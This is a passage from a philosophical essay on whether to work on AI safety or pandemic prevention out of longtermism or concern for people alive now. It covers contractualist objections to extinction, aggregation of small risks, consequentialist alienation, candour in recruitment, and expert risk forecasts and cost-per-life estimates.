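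Frick's reason therefore doesn't grow with the size of the future, so nobody can use it to justify staking everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance. But it is also hard to weigh against other concerns. The graduate may agree that humanity is worth preserving and still not know how many children's deaths from measles she should accept for a slightly better chance of preserving it.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to eventually reverse and favour an earlier end. That conclusion is speculative, but it supports Kosoy's starting point. Someone may have a more dependable reason to want humanity to last if she wants it for the sake of the people and projects she loves than if she wants it to increase total value.

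It is a separate question whether causing extinction would wrong anyone. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches it as a contractualist. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject on her own behalf. She considers four possible objections to extinction:

- Millions of people would never be born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
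- People alive at the time would suffer pain or death.
- They would also suffer psychologically, for instance from knowing that nobody will come after them.

Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two. People who never exist can't reject anything, and the loss of civilisation isn't any particular person's complaint. On her account, an engineered pandemic is clearly wrong because it would kill people against their will, but there is much less to object to if humanity freely and contentedly stopped having children.

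Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that keeping possible people from being born is not a reason extinction is wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to both and challenge an assumption the two share about merely possible people. People can work on AI safety or biosecurity without settling this dispute, because both fields mostly try to prevent extinctions that would kill a great many people.

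Human extinction might also wrong the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the ancestors who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Toby Ord makes a related appeal to Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership of generations. About 10,000 generations have passed the world on, and someone moved by that has a reason to help prevent their own generation from being the last.

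This is close to what many people feel about an old family farm, and it needs no estimate of how many people will live later. But most of those ancestors were probably thinking of their children and grandchildren, who have already had the benefit. Ord also counts people moved by the past as longtermists, as long as they think it gives them an extra reason to prevent extinction. If he is right, the difference between longtermism and direct concern is partly one of definition.

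Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that Christian morality largely agrees with effective altruism that reducing existential risk is extremely important, but for different reasons. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have some moral status today because we can expect them to exist, and so they have some rights today, though less stringent ones than people now living have. He thinks respecting those rights should still be a key moral priority. When a Thomist, a contractualist and a defender of future people's rights all object to the same catastrophe, a person can be fairly confident that it is worth preventing without knowing which of them is right.

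### Who has to act

Some of these reasons apply to some people much more than others. Charlotte Unruh observes that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit. A company that releases a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on 8 billion people who never agreed to it. Most people would object before working out that the expected toll is 80 million deaths, just as they would object to a neighbour who stored explosives in a shared basement.

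A duty not to impose risk binds AI developers, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, the governments that license them, and the employees of all three. A safety researcher at an AI company therefore has a stronger reason to reduce the risk than an outsider has. The graduate isn't endangering anyone. Helping to stop people who are would be admirable, but her duty to do so is a duty to aid, not a duty to refrain from harm. The same is true for everyone when a pandemic has a natural origin, because nobody imposed the risk.

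Unruh and strong longtermists disagree about how demanding that duty is. In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), she disputes Greaves and MacAskill's claim that high stakes can oblige people to choose a near-best option. She calls their position "constrained utilitarianism" and says it treats every opportunity to help as a duty unless a person's prerogative to pursue her own life outweighs it. She thinks deontologists, who believe that some acts are right or wrong apart from their results, can reject this view of beneficence.

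*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* replies that Greaves and MacAskill's principle is very modest. Moderate deontologists already think that high enough stakes can justify breaking even a serious moral rule. The principle doesn't go that far, and someone who believes in unbreakable rules could accept it.

The reply shows that a deontologist could accept the principle, but she may still have good reason not to. Many deontologists think everyone has a duty to do a fair amount to help others, with considerable freedom over whom to help and how. On that view, taking the pandemic job is good, but the graduate does nothing wrong if she joins the measles charity instead. Nanda's position is similar. He disagrees with people who think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming is an even bigger problem, but he calls their views justifiable. Direct concern alone is not enough to show that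 the graduate *must* choose the pandemic job.

### Whether one career makes a difference

However terrible a catastrophe would be, the graduate may be unable to affect it. If her monitoring system never works, she will have spent her career on a good cause without helping anybody. So she has to ask how likely she is to make a difference, which seems to bring back the calculation that direct concern was supposed to avoid.

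The problem is worst for a purely personal appeal. Suppose she cares about 200 people and, as in the earlier example, one more safety worker lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Her career would then save an expected 0.00002 lives among those 200, which is probably less than she could save by checking their smoke alarms.

Yglesias ran into the same limit in his own work. He takes AI risk seriously and has said so in his column, but he writes five columns a week and thinks repeating himself would help nobody. He has written more about pandemics because he has specific policies to recommend there, whereas he has run out of useful things to do about AI. Slow Boring readers might wrongly infer that he cares more about pandemics. He concludes that arguments over which cause to "prioritise" are partly fake, since many people face no real trade-off. The graduate does face one, because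 she can accept only one of the two jobs.

One reply appeals to shared responsibility. In the worked example, 10,000 workers together lower the risk by one percentage point, which saves two of her 200 people in expectation, 100,000 times what she achieves for them by herself. Everyone is better off if enough people do this work, and she can't reasonably expect others to do it while she stays out because her own share is tiny. Kosoy similarly says that she doesn't accept the radical sacrifices utilitarians demand for strangers, but that she is committed to cooperating and supports norms that reward people for making the world better, since this is in everyone's interest.

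This argument works well against the excuse that a small contribution doesn't count, but members of a group can share responsibility for an achievement only if the group achieves something. People in AI safety and biosecurity disagree about which projects lower the danger, and some believe that careless work raises it, so the graduate needs evidence about the project she plans to join. Shared responsibility also gives her an equally good reason to join the people who are wiping out measles. Her fair share of the work in a field may be nothing if the field already has all the workers it can use.

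Professional duties are another reason to act without calculating expected value. An aircraft inspector who skips a row of rivets will almost certainly cause no harm, but she still does wrong, because checking them is her job. A biosecurity officer has the same kind of duty, so she doesn't need to work out each morning whether that day's samples are worth testing.

Those duties begin when she accepts the job, so she can't use them to decide whether to accept it. At most, they show that one person doesn't have to see to everything. A reader of Yglesias's column defended the aquarium's donors in this way. He suggested that saving the most lives may be the most important thing, but that it isn't necessarily *their* part in improving society. He had chosen to work on climate change because it suited his skills in research, communication and mathematics. A trained biologist could give the same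 reason for working on pandemics. The problem with this reasoning is that people tend to conclude that their part is whatever they already wanted to do.

The most convincing reply is to set a threshold of reasonable effort. The graduate has enough reason to take the job if the danger is grave, her work has a decent chance of reducing it, and she can do it without ruining her life. This holds even if some other career would do more good.

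She needs only very rough numbers for this. Suppose she wants to do at least as much good as an ordinary British doctor, who saves about three lives over a career on Greg Lewis's estimate. In the worked example, a marginal safety worker saves 800 people now alive if the whole field lowers extinction risk by one percentage point. For her to save three, the field has to lower it by only about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 27,000, so she would still match the doctor if her estimate were 250 times too high.

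So she still needs the calculation to check that her work isn't futile or harmful, but she doesn't need it to rank the pandemic job against every other job. A critic could reply that she is wasting an opportunity if she settles for doing enough good when she could easily have learned that another career would save ten times as many people. That complaint is fair when the information is reliable and easy to get. When the numbers are guesses, a tenfold difference may reflect only the moods of the people who made them.

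### One patient or millions of small risks

Non-consequentialist morality can also count against the pandemic job. Many people think a doctor should save the patient in front of her rather than slightly lower a risk to millions of strangers, even if lowering the risk would save more lives in expectation.

Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) gives a precise example of this thought. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die, or he can fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. Its people face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes, and the research would halve it. This lowers each person's risk by 1 in 2 million, which saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment.

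Arthur should fund the research if he is free to add up everyone's benefits, but Curran doubts that he is. She describes a driverless train that is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can pull a lever to stop it, but that will make all the passengers very late. The bystander ought to pull the lever however many passengers there are. If the delays could add up, enough of them would outweigh the man's life, so it seems that small complaints shouldn't always combine to outweigh a large one.

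The alternative is to compare people one at a time. Suppose everyone in Arthur's example has 40 years left to live. Each patient stands to gain nearly all of those years from the treatment. Each citizen stands to gain a 1 in 2 million chance of those years, which is worth about ten minutes. Every patient therefore has a much stronger claim than any citizen. The graduate's case is even weaker by this measure, because a one-in-ten-million reduction in extinction risk is worth about two minutes to each person on Earth.

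Some philosophers let weaker claims add up against a stronger one when they are close enough to it in strength. They might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but they would still stop the train. Ten minutes of expected life is presumably too little to count against 40 years, so on this view too, Arthur should treat the patients.

Curran mainly uses this argument against longtermism, but the people in her example are alive today. So someone who justifies the pandemic job by direct concern, and who refuses to let tiny benefits add up without limit, can't avoid the argument by leaving out future generations.

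The comparison so far has been *ex ante*, meaning it measures how an option changes each particular person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. An *ex post* comparison considers whoever would turn out to be harmed, and weights that person's complaint by how much the option changes the chance of the harm happening at all. (Without this weighting, a single islander could veto a flight path because a falling plane might conceivably kill them.) Curran illustrates the difference with five doses of medicine. Bernard is dying and needs all five. Five other people need one each, and exactly one of them will otherwise fall ill and die. Ex ante, Bernard faces certain death and the others a one-in-five chance, so he gets the medicine. Ex post, there is one death on either side, so the complaints are equally strong.

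Ex post reasoning would justify Arthur's research too only if people's risks were separate rather than shared. A disease that strikes people independently, at one in a million, will kill about 100 people in a country of 100 million, so halving the risk will almost certainly save somebody. By contrast, an AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so halving its probability will almost certainly save no one.

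| Arthur's money pays for | Lives saved, in expectation | Strongest claim, ex ante | Strongest claim, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for ten patients | 10 | Near-certain rescue from death | Near-certain rescue from death |
| Halving a shared AI risk | 50 | 1-in-2-million chance of rescue | 1-in-2-million chance of rescue |
| Halving an equal but independent risk of disease | 50 | 1-in-2-million chance of rescue | Near-certain rescue of somebody |

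This is why Curran finds that claims for preventing catastrophe are typically very weak from both perspectives. The claims for measles vaccination are stronger ex post, because vaccinating enough children is nearly certain to save some of them.

An ex ante contractualist can reply that contractualists ask which general principles people could accept, so they should judge the whole policy of preventing catastrophes rather than Arthur's donation or any one career. Together, the 10,000 workers lower the risk by one percentage point, which adds nearly five months to the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left. If each worker costs $100,000 a year for 40 years, the policy costs $40 billion, or $5 for each person alive. Few people could reasonably object to paying that much for the extra life expectancy.

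The graduate's real alternative also differs from Arthur's, because she isn't abandoning ten patients whose names she knows. Suppose measles would kill one in 500 of the unvaccinated children in her district, and each would otherwise live another 60 years. The vaccine then gives each child about six weeks of life in expectation. That is far more than the two minutes her own safety career gives each person, but less than the five months from the whole field. Safety workers all protect the same people, so the benefits to each person add up, whereas extra vaccinators mostly reach different children.

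Someone who is certain to die without treatment still has a stronger claim than anyone who gains five months. A strict ex ante contractualist has to put that patient first, which can have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose Bernard's five doses could instead protect 100 people, ten of whom will otherwise die. Each of the 100 faces only a one-in-ten chance of death, so Bernard's claim is stronger than that of any one of them. He gets the doses, and ten people die. A less strict version could let the 100 claims add up, on the ground that a one-in-ten chance of death is serious enough to compete with a certain one. The safety workers would need a one-in-a-hundred chance to be serious enough too, and contractualists can disagree about whether it is.

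The comparison with vaccines also depends on how much the safety workers achieve. If all 10,000 of them together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each person gains about two weeks, and the children with measles have the stronger claim.

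## Whether calculation can be the standard and concern the motive

The graduate has been weighing expected value and direct concern as rival reasons for taking the pandemic job. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would say the two don't compete. On their view, the calculation settles which career is right, and concern for the people she loves motivates her once she is in it.

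This proposal is easier to test with a second person, a researcher who works on AI safety because she is afraid that AI will kill her two young children. Her manager, a convinced longtermist, says he is glad she feels that way, because frightened parents work hard and hard work in this field has a high expected value. He means it as a compliment, but she may well find it chilling.

### A standard of rightness and a decision procedure

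A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the thinking a person should use to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the theory that the right act is whichever one does the most for everyone's well-being. Critics had objected that the theory fails when people try to apply it to real situations. Bales replied that they had mistaken a standard of rightness for a decision procedure.

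Someone who sees a child fall into a pond and stops to estimate the consequences of a rescue may act too late. If the standard is good results, she will meet it more often by training herself to jump in without calculating. Nobody could calculate before every act anyway, because calculating is itself an act and would need its own earlier calculation, and so on without end.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to leading the life that does the most good but not to any particular way of thinking. Railton compares two model husbands. When a friend remarks on how well John treats his wife, Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Juan says that he loves his wife, Linda. Only when his friend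 asks about the needier people he could be helping does Juan add that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was worst off. Juan acts from love, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

The researcher could be like Juan. She doesn't think about 8 billion people while she debugs her code, but she would leave if she found that her lab was making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

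Railton accepts that a good character will sometimes lead to a wrong act. In his example, Juan and Linda live in different places and normally see each other every other week, but Juan pays for an extra trip because Linda seems depressed. Railton says the trip was wrong because Juan could have done more good by giving the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. But a man who would have donated the fare instead would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and do less good over his whole life. Juan should therefore keep the character that led him to visit her.

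The researcher will face this conflict whenever a child is ill. In the earlier worked example, a marginal safety career saves 800 people in expectation over 40 years, or about one every two and a half weeks. If she spends two weeks nursing her son and never makes up the time, she gives up about three-quarters of a life. Railton would have to say that she acts wrongly, and also that she should remain the kind of mother who does it. (By "wrong" he means only that she could have done something better. He treats blame as a separate question.)

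Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, considers applying the test of usefulness to motives as well as acts. According to Railton, Adams suggests that a person's duty is whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of her. On this view, the researcher is right to stay at her son's bedside if that conscience would keep her there. Railton rejects this because he thinks even the most useful conscience can demand the wrong act.

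Railton's standard also needs to use expected value if it is to justify these careers. He states it in terms of actual results, though he notes that the argument would be much the same with expected value. A worker who lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. If only actual results counted, nearly every such worker would have done better to take an ordinary job and save 80 people through donations.

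### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might justify saving her by saying that she is his wife and that a man may save his wife in situations like this. Williams replied that this gives the rescuer "one thought too many". The wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife.

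Michael Stocker makes a similar complaint in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976) with an example. A patient is recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith crosses town to visit him again. The patient thanks him warmly. Smith protests that he always tries to do his duty, and the patient takes this for modesty until he realises that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he thought he ought to, perhaps knowing of nobody who needed cheering up more.

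Stocker thinks the theory is at fault as well as Smith. Love and friendship are among the best things in life, and any decent theory should value them. But a person who loves someone has to care about her for her own sake. If he cares about her only because their relationship produces good, anyone with whom he could produce as much good would do just as well. Someone who takes the theory's reasons as his own motives loses the love he should value according to the theory. He can keep that love only by acting on motives that have nothing to do with the theory. Stocker calls this split between reasons and motives a kind of schizophrenia.

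The manager has offered the researcher that split. If she adopted his reason, she would value her fear because it makes her productive, and her children would no longer be part of the reason. If she ignored him, she could go on as before, but his justification would play no part in her life. Stocker asks why anyone should be interested in a theory that people can't put into practice.

Railton answers that she can keep the fear as her motive and use the theory to check her life from time to time. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think this misidentifies the problem. Even if a consequentialist never thinks about the general good when he is with his friends, his commitment to it still governs the friendship, because the conditions on which someone would end a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is.

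Railton had already argued that a commitment can depend on conditions and still be genuine. A woman devoted to both her husband and her child can't let each commitment override everything else, since the two may conflict, but she can still love both. Juan's conditions come from his moral character, which may be part of what Linda loves in him. This is a reasonable defence of Juan's marriage, but it is less useful to the researcher, because Railton cites a parent's commitment to a child as one that is remarkably free of conditions.

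She can avoid the difficulty by making only her job conditional, not her love for her children. If her lab turned out to be increasing the danger, she would want to resign *because* she loves them, and she would need no theory of the general good for that. She would need one only as a reason to leave useful work for something more useful.

*The Alienation Objection*, an article on how utilitarians can respond to these criticisms, presents the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's different answer. He argues that overall well-being matters only because each individual matters, and that wanting to promote the total is shorthand for wanting each person's life to go well. On this account, the total matters because it includes the researcher's children and everyone else's, so the manager reverses the explanation when he says her children matter because protecting them adds to the total. Her fear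 is useful, but it is also an appropriate response to what is at stake. The article adds that if people should be more impartial, they may need to care more about strangers rather than less about their families. People pay close attention to those they know and mostly ignore everyone else, so they are more likely to underestimate how much strangers matter.

Chappell's answer is better than the manager's, but it doesn't support everything the manager believes. It gives the researcher no reason to put her own children ahead of other people's. It is also much easier to apply to people who are already alive, because she can imagine another parent's fear for another child. If humanity dies out, the 500 trillion people in Sagan's estimate will never become particular individuals whom anyone could have let down. Most of the value in a longtermist's calculation comes from these possible people. He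 can still wish them well, but that is very different from a mother's fear for her daughter.

*The alienation objection to consequentialism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in its author's experience, effective altruists discussed this objection less than other objections, although most of them are consequentialists or lean that way. This may be because they argue mostly about jobs and donations, where the objection is weaker.

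### Why a career is different

Stocker concedes that a person can feed the sick well from any motive. A wastewater monitor will detect a virus whether the engineer built it out of love for humanity or to get a promotion, whereas Smith's visit is worth less to the patient because of why he came. Stocker also thinks it less troubling to pursue a goal indirectly in large-scale matters such as a country's economy, and preventing pandemics is more like managing an economy than being a friend.

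Choosing a career also allows more time for thought. Williams's rescuer has a few seconds to save his wife, while the graduate has perhaps a month to decide between two written offers, and strangers will gain or lose from either choice. Some of them are children at risk of measles, whose parents are as frightened as the researcher. If the graduate refuses to compare the jobs because comparison feels cold, she isn't being loyal to anyone, since for her the extra thought is part of taking those strangers seriously.

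Railton's check is also easier to carry out in a career than in a personal relationship. Stocker doubts that an egoist who had trained himself to love other people could keep track of whether it was making him happier. He would need a mental alarm clock to remind him to check, and would otherwise have to hide part of himself from the rest. The researcher's contract renewals, funding reviews and offers from other labs give her occasions to check. She can spend a weekend asking whether her work lowers the danger, then return to it without deceiving herself. Linda, however, would have reason to object if Juan reviewed their marriage every time his contract came up.

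The check matters because fear is a poor guide to responding to danger. Stocker warns that people who pursue a goal indirectly may end up with something other than what they wanted. A mother who is afraid of a pandemic might join a biosecurity lab, but she might also move her family to a remote farm. She would be acting from direct concern in either case, but only the lab work would do anything for people outside her family.

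A person can choose her career by calculation and act from concern once she is in it, but this arrangement favors expected value. If expected value is the standard of rightness, direct concern counts only as long as it produces good results. Bales's distinction answers one objection to utilitarianism but doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the arrangement.

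She could also swap the two roles. Suppose the researcher's standard of rightness is that people should make a reasonable effort to prevent grave harm to those around them, which doesn't require her to maximise anything. She might still use expected value as her decision procedure when she compares two labs, because she wants her effort to achieve something. Nanda, who is sceptical of total utilitarianism but relies on estimates of the risk, is closer to this arrangement than to Railton's.

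### Persuading people with someone else's reason

In another of Stocker's examples, a patient in a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist says, "Very soon." The patient discovers that the psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks is good for them to hear. The patient might learn to work out the psychiatrist's real opinions, but they can hardly have an honest conversation. A recruiter who is moved by trillions of future lives but talks to students only about their families has to ask whether he is doing the same thing.

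Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, defended some concealment in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that it can be right to do something and recommend it privately when it would be wrong to recommend it openly, and that it can be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He added that utilitarians would probably do best to keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

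Williams used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor, for an arrangement in which an elite governs by utilitarian reasoning while everyone else follows simpler rules without knowing what those rules are for. Even if the elite calculates correctly, it is managing people who never get to dispute its reasons. Williams also thought a similar division could occur within one person, who believes the theory in quiet moments but has to live without thinking about it. This is close to Stocker's complaint.

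A publicity condition would rule out esoteric morality. As Railton states it, people must always be able to recognise a true ethical theory and teach it openly without violating it. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known discussion of such a condition. Railton rejects the condition because it exempts one kind of act, the teaching of ethics, from judgement by its consequences, and so assumes from the start that consequentialism is false. He imagines an all-knowing demon who inflicts terrible punishments on humanity unless people reason like Kantians. Consequentialists in that world should become Kantians, and perhaps even make everyone forget consequentialism, but consequentialism could still be true.

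Railton's demon example succeeds against a condition that must hold in every possible circumstance, but a recruiter at a university careers fair is not in the demon's world. He is talking to a student who may spend 40 years on what he recommends and who assumes that he is telling her what he thinks. To appeal to Railton, he would need strong evidence that candour would do great harm, and a suspicion that fewer students would sign up falls far short of that.

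Effective altruists discussed the problem openly in 2023, after Claire Zabel published her proposal to put existential risk first in recruitment. She had written it as a memo for a retreat the previous July, and posting it was the opposite of what Sidgwick advised. She made the proposal partly for the sake of honesty, because she thought it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism when the organisers want and expect them to end up somewhere more specific, even if the reasoning that leads there is sound. A student may join a course on how to do the most good and learn months later that the organisers were fairly confident from the first session that the answer was AI.

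A commenter using the name JBentham replied that Zabel's alternative had a similar problem, because it also seemed potentially dishonest to work out how to get people to do things on grounds that the persuaders don't find most compelling themselves. He thought persuaders could do this well by being honest about their own views and making it clear that they were appealing to people with different ones.

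Zabel worries that recruiters hide where their argument leads, which is a reason to tell students about existential risk from the start. JBentham worries that they hide their own reasons, so his complaint applies even to a longtermist who mentions existential risk from the start but doesn't explain why he himself cares about it. A recruiter can satisfy both by telling students where he expects the argument to lead and why he accepts it.

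A longtermist doesn't have to give every reason he has. A surgeon who chose her specialty because she finds the liver fascinating can still tell a patient that an operation will save his life, which is true and matters to him. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Zabel, said she would gladly take on talented people motivated only by their interest in the mathematics. Her own reason for the work is quite different, but she wouldn't be deceiving them by appealing to that interest. Similarly, a longtermist can tell a student that AI might kill her family. He believes it, it is a good reason to want the danger reduced, and he would presumably care about it even if he gave up longtermism.

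He goes too far if he lets her believe something false that affects her decision, such as that her family is his main reason too, or that her taking the job will make her family noticeably safer. On the earlier figures, one career lowers each person's risk by one in ten million. He can honestly say that the whole field might make her family safer and that she would be contributing to it.

In the discussion of Zabel's post, a commenter called Arepo pointed out another way to mislead people. Recruiters may invite someone to help stop everyone she loves from dying, and tell her only later that they mean AI and, occasionally, pandemics that would kill everybody, because they aren't much interested in nuclear war or in disasters that kill 90% of people. Each statement might be accurate when they make it. But "existential risk" and "a risk to you and your family" cover different dangers, and a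 recruiter who knows that his organisation will fund only work on the first should tell her before she applies.

Jelle Donders, another commenter, wanted organisers to explain what they care about and how existential risk fits into their reasoning. The recruiter could do this without a lecture on population ethics. He could tell the student that his main reason is the number of people who might live in the future, that many of his colleagues are afraid for people alive today, and that she can do the work for either reason. If she asks what difference the reason makes, he should answer her.

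## The arithmetic when only people alive now count

A recruiter who tells a student she can do this work for either reason assumes that both reasons will lead her to it. Suppose she cares only about people alive today and wants to save as many of them as she can. She needs to know how likely the catastrophes are, how much money or effort it takes to make them less likely, and how many people the same resources would save elsewhere. Nanda's argument covers only how likely the catastrophes are. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) complained that the argument doesn't calculate how far anyone can reduce the risks or compare this work numerically with other ways of helping.

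### How likely the catastrophes are

The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

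People who work on preventing these catastrophes tend to give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports 59 people's estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, given in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk. One of them put extinction itself below 10%. The group is self-selected, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of a broader group of 2,778 AI researchers. The forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* gives their median for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

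Recent figures for engineered pandemics are scarcer. Shulman and Thornley derive one from the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025 its users gave a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that, if it does, an engineered pathogen will be the cause. Multiplying the two gives 7.6%. Shulman and Thornley also cite Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate for extinction was 2%.

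| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
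| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcomes such as extinction | About 5% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Engineered pathogen cuts the population by 10% or more, by 2100 | 7.6% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century | 3% |

Nanda's thresholds of 1% for AI and 0.1% for biology are for extinction. Many people would survive most of the disasters in the table, so comparing the table with the thresholds requires a guess at how often a catastrophe ends in extinction. One source for that guess is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, a ratio of 30%. Among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%, a ratio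 of 11%.

Applying those ratios to the 2026 forecasts gives a risk of extinction from AI by 2100 of 1.1% to 3% if progress is rapid, and 0.2% to 0.6% if it is slow. So AI passes Nanda's test in the rapid scenario but fails it in the slow one. Biology passes if at least one in 76 of the pandemics that Metaculus users forecast would cause extinction. Both ratios from the tournament are far higher than that, but they cover every kind of catastrophe. The share for pandemics may be lower, because a virus would have to reach very isolated people to kill everyone.

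Forecasters disagree much more than these medians suggest. A commenter on the survey of safety leaders found that the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out seven people who answered zero. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to get 22 people on opposite sides to work through their differences. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

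The participants counted as existential only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the other group and 1% even among the sceptics. These estimates matter more to someone who cares only about present people, because she has no special reason to worry about whether the survivors' descendants recover.

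### What a life costs

Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the people now alive. At $5,000 a life, malaria charities would need $400 billion to save as many. (They couldn't spend nearly that much at that price, so the comparison is useful to a donor or a worker rather than a treasury.) Reducing the risk saves more lives per dollar if a percentage point costs less than $400 billion. To break even, $1 billion has to lower the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. The marginal safety worker in the earlier example, whose career costs $4 million in salary, exactly breaks even.

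In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander similarly calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities like those GiveWell recommends. He doubted that anyone would ever face a choice between the two, because nobody can reliably calculate chances that small and because $30 million could probably buy a much better chance of preventing an apocalypse.

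Lifland found neither reason convincing. A single day's work by an average safety researcher surely has an effect of one in a million or less, and people still think it worth doing. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million effect is the same rate as paying $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points. A proposed fund had hoped to buy 0.01 points for between $100 million and $1 billion, so Alexander's break-even price is only three times the top of that range. Lifland thought estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

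Thornley gave an estimate in the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. On the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, funding risk reduction saves the life of one person alive today for about $9,000 in expectation, and the same money would save about two people through malaria prevention. (Dividing $400 billion by half a percentage point of 9 billion people gives roughly his figure.) Another commenter called this clearly wrong, arguing that even if it took a second Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, to reduce existential risk by "a mere 1%", the project would save present lives for $325 each.

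Lifland's own figure for AI is close to that. He took an old 80,000 Hours guess that spending another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%, assumed the spending would last 30 years, and read the 1% as a hundredth of a 10% risk. The result is $375 a life. For biology, he started with a paper that estimated a 1% cut in the risk would cost $250 billion. With Ord's 3% risk, that comes to $104,000 a life. Lifland divided this by a hundred to get about $1,000, partly because the paper had called its estimate conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics.

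The size of that adjustment can change which cause ranks higher. For nuclear war, Lifland made the same paper's estimate only ten times more favourable and got $1,250 a life. If he had used a factor of a hundred there too, preventing nuclear war would have cost $125 a life, less than his figure for AI safety.

Gregory Lewis, the doctor who left medicine for biosecurity, was much less optimistic in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He counted 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion every year would lower it to 0.99%.

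On those inputs, one year's spending lowers that year's risk by one in a million and saves about 250,000 years of life, at $4,000 each. When Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers for his inputs, he got a mean of $9,200 per year of life, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. Malaria charities mostly save young children. If saving a child costs $5,000 and she has 60 years ahead of her, each year of life costs about $83.

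Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is probably not the best buy for someone who discounts future people, and that anyone who finds otherwise should be suspicious. But he still considered it a good buy, because it compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. A commenter on his post had earlier done a simpler sum, in which spending $1 billion on safety research cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9% and so saves lives for $125 each.

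| Calculation | What the money is supposed to buy | Fall in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on Lewis's post, AI | $1 billion cuts a 10% risk by a hundredth | 0.1 | $125 |
| Reply to Thornley | $26 billion cuts the risk by one point | 0.04 | $325 |
| Lifland, AI | $3 billion cuts a 10% risk by a hundredth | 0.03 | $375 |
| Lifland, biology, adjusted | About $2.5 billion cuts a 3% risk by a hundredth | 0.01 | $1,000 |
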